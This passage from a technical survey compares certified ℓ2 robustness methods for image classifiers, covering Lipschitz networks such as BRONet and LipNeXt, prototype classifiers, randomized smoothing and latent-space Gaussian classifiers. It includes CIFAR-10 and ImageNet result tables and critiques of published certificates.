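If a network has Lipschitz constant L, its certified ℓ2 radius is the gap between its two highest class scores divided by √2·L. The √2 is needed because an attacker can lower one score while raising the other. Brau and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but changing the image by about 0.07 closes it. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

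These networks normally end in a linear layer, but their results are still relevant to prototypes because a nearest prototype classifier with one prototype per class is also a linear classifier of the features. The quadratic terms cancel when we compare squared Euclidean distances. If we knew L for its network, we could certify the classifier in a single pass with the hyperplane formula divided by L.

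### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced BRONet in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. BRONet builds orthogonal layers from a formula that needs no iterative approximation. They argue that a network with a small L can't give every image a large margin, so their loss puts less weight on images that already have one, much as Voráček and Hein cap the radius when they train prototypes.

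*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the strongest deterministic results. Its network uses the third method and keeps its matrices orthogonal during training. Instead of using convolutions, it shifts some of the features by one position, which also preserves lengths. Preserving lengths matters in a deep network because if each of 32 layers shrank every difference by 5%, only 19% of it would remain at the end, and the margins would shrink too.

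The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2. "Synthetic" means that training also used images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel prototypes, Voráček and Hein | 49.2 | 41.9 | – | – |
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet, synthetic | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
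| LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, synthetic | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The best LipNeXt model has a higher certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 than the pixel prototypes have without any attack. LipNeXt is also more robust on average than the deep prototypes. Even without synthetic images, its figures imply a mean certified radius of at least 0.25, while the Carlini–Wagner attack broke GLVQ with the penalty at a mean distance of 0.194. The LipNeXt models are much larger, though, with at least 256 million parameters.

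Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy under AutoAttack, but ordinary accuracy is an upper bound on exact robust accuracy. For their best model, exact robust accuracy is therefore between 81.7% and 92.7% at 36/255, and between 55.8% and 92.7% at 108/255. AutoAttack would probably narrow the second range considerably. For the 2020 Euclidean GLVQ model at 36/255, the accuracy certified by the hypothesis margin was only 3.4 points below the exact value, so the networks' advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from accuracy rather than a tighter proof.

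An ℓ2 limit of 36/255 allows only small changes. The customary ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes about 12 times as large. More training data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%.

On ImageNet at ε = 36/255, LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% ordinary and 41.2% certified accuracy, compared with 52.3% and 40.7% for BRONet with synthetic images. At ε = 1, a LipNeXt model trained for that radius reaches 41.0% ordinary and 22.4% certified accuracy.

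A certificate of this kind also depends on the software that computes it. Some implementations estimate a layer's largest singular value by an iterative method that approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. An error of 1% per layer over 32 layers would make the true L 37% larger than the estimate. Brau and colleagues report that an audit by Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the code of one such certifier, GloRo. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

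### Smoothing the features

Randomized smoothing limits how much a network stretches distances by adding noise to the input, so it works with any network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches against ℓ2 changes to the input.

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, apply smoothing to prototypes. In few-shot learning, a classifier has to recognize new classes from a handful of examples. Here the prototype of a class is the average feature vector of its one or five examples. The network scales every feature vector f(x) to length 1, and the smoothed version averages over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

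$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\text{noise})\big], \qquad L = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

This L holds for every network f. At σ = 1, L is 0.80, so a feature radius of 0.4 becomes an input radius of 0.5.

Nobody can compute g exactly, so the method averages the features of many noisy copies. The squared distance from this average to a prototype tends to be too large because it includes the remaining noise. Pautov and colleagues avoid this bias by computing two independent averages, subtracting the prototype from each and taking the dot product. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability. In tests on birds, CIFAR images and a subset of ImageNet, the method failed to identify the nearest prototype for 1.2% to 3.8% of images. Certification took 0.04 seconds per bird image with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

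The published feature radius has two errors. First, it divides by 2‖c₂ − c₁‖², where c₁ and c₂ are the two nearest prototypes, but the correct hyperplane formula divides by 2‖c₂ − c₁‖. For prototypes 0.5 apart, the printed formula doubles the radius. Second, it considers only these two prototypes, but a third can have a nearer boundary. With features at 0 on a line and prototypes of different classes at 0.5, 0.55 and −0.6, the nearest prototype's boundary with the second is at 0.525, but its boundary with the third is at −0.05. Taking the minimum radius over all wrong-class prototypes, as Voráček and Hein do, would fix the second error. The pseudocode repeats both errors, so the published certified accuracies may be too high.

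### Classifiers in a pretrained latent space

*Certifiably Robust Classifiers for Gaussian Mixtures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, an anonymous conference submission, starts from an adversarially trained version of CLIP. Further training makes the features of each class resemble a Gaussian cloud. The classifier compares an image's features with the centre of each cloud, using a distance that accounts for the cloud's shape. If two clouds are round, equally wide and equally common, this is a nearest prototype classifier, and the paper's certificate reduces to the hyperplane formula. In the running example, the certificate gives 1.0, the true radius.

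Dividing by the network's L gives a radius in the input. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 90.1% ordinary accuracy and certified accuracies of 84.5% at ε = 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1. These would be far better than LipNeXt's, but they aren't proven, because the paper estimates L separately for each image with CLEVER, which samples slopes near the image and extrapolates to the largest one. If the samples miss a steep direction, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. The paper sets a confidence level of 99.9%, but that holds only if the extrapolation is right, whereas the confidence level in randomized smoothing comes from a theorem.

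The next table compares ImageNet results. The first three rows come from *Certifiably Robust Classifiers for Gaussian Mixtures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. DensePure and the method below it are forms of randomized smoothing that use a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying.

| Method | Reported certified accuracy, ε = 1 | ε = 2 | Time per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
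| DensePure | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36 minutes | with high probability |
| Denoising with a pretrained diffusion model | 54.3% | 29.5% | 26 minutes | with high probability |
| Gaussian clouds in latent space | 45.7% | 31.1% | 2.7 minutes | only if the estimate of L is high enough |
| LipNeXt | 22.4% | – | one pass | deterministic |

Smoothing therefore certifies up to three times as many images as LipNeXt at ε = 1, but it takes far more computation. According to Hu and colleagues, this is why most evaluations of smoothing use 1,000 images or fewer.
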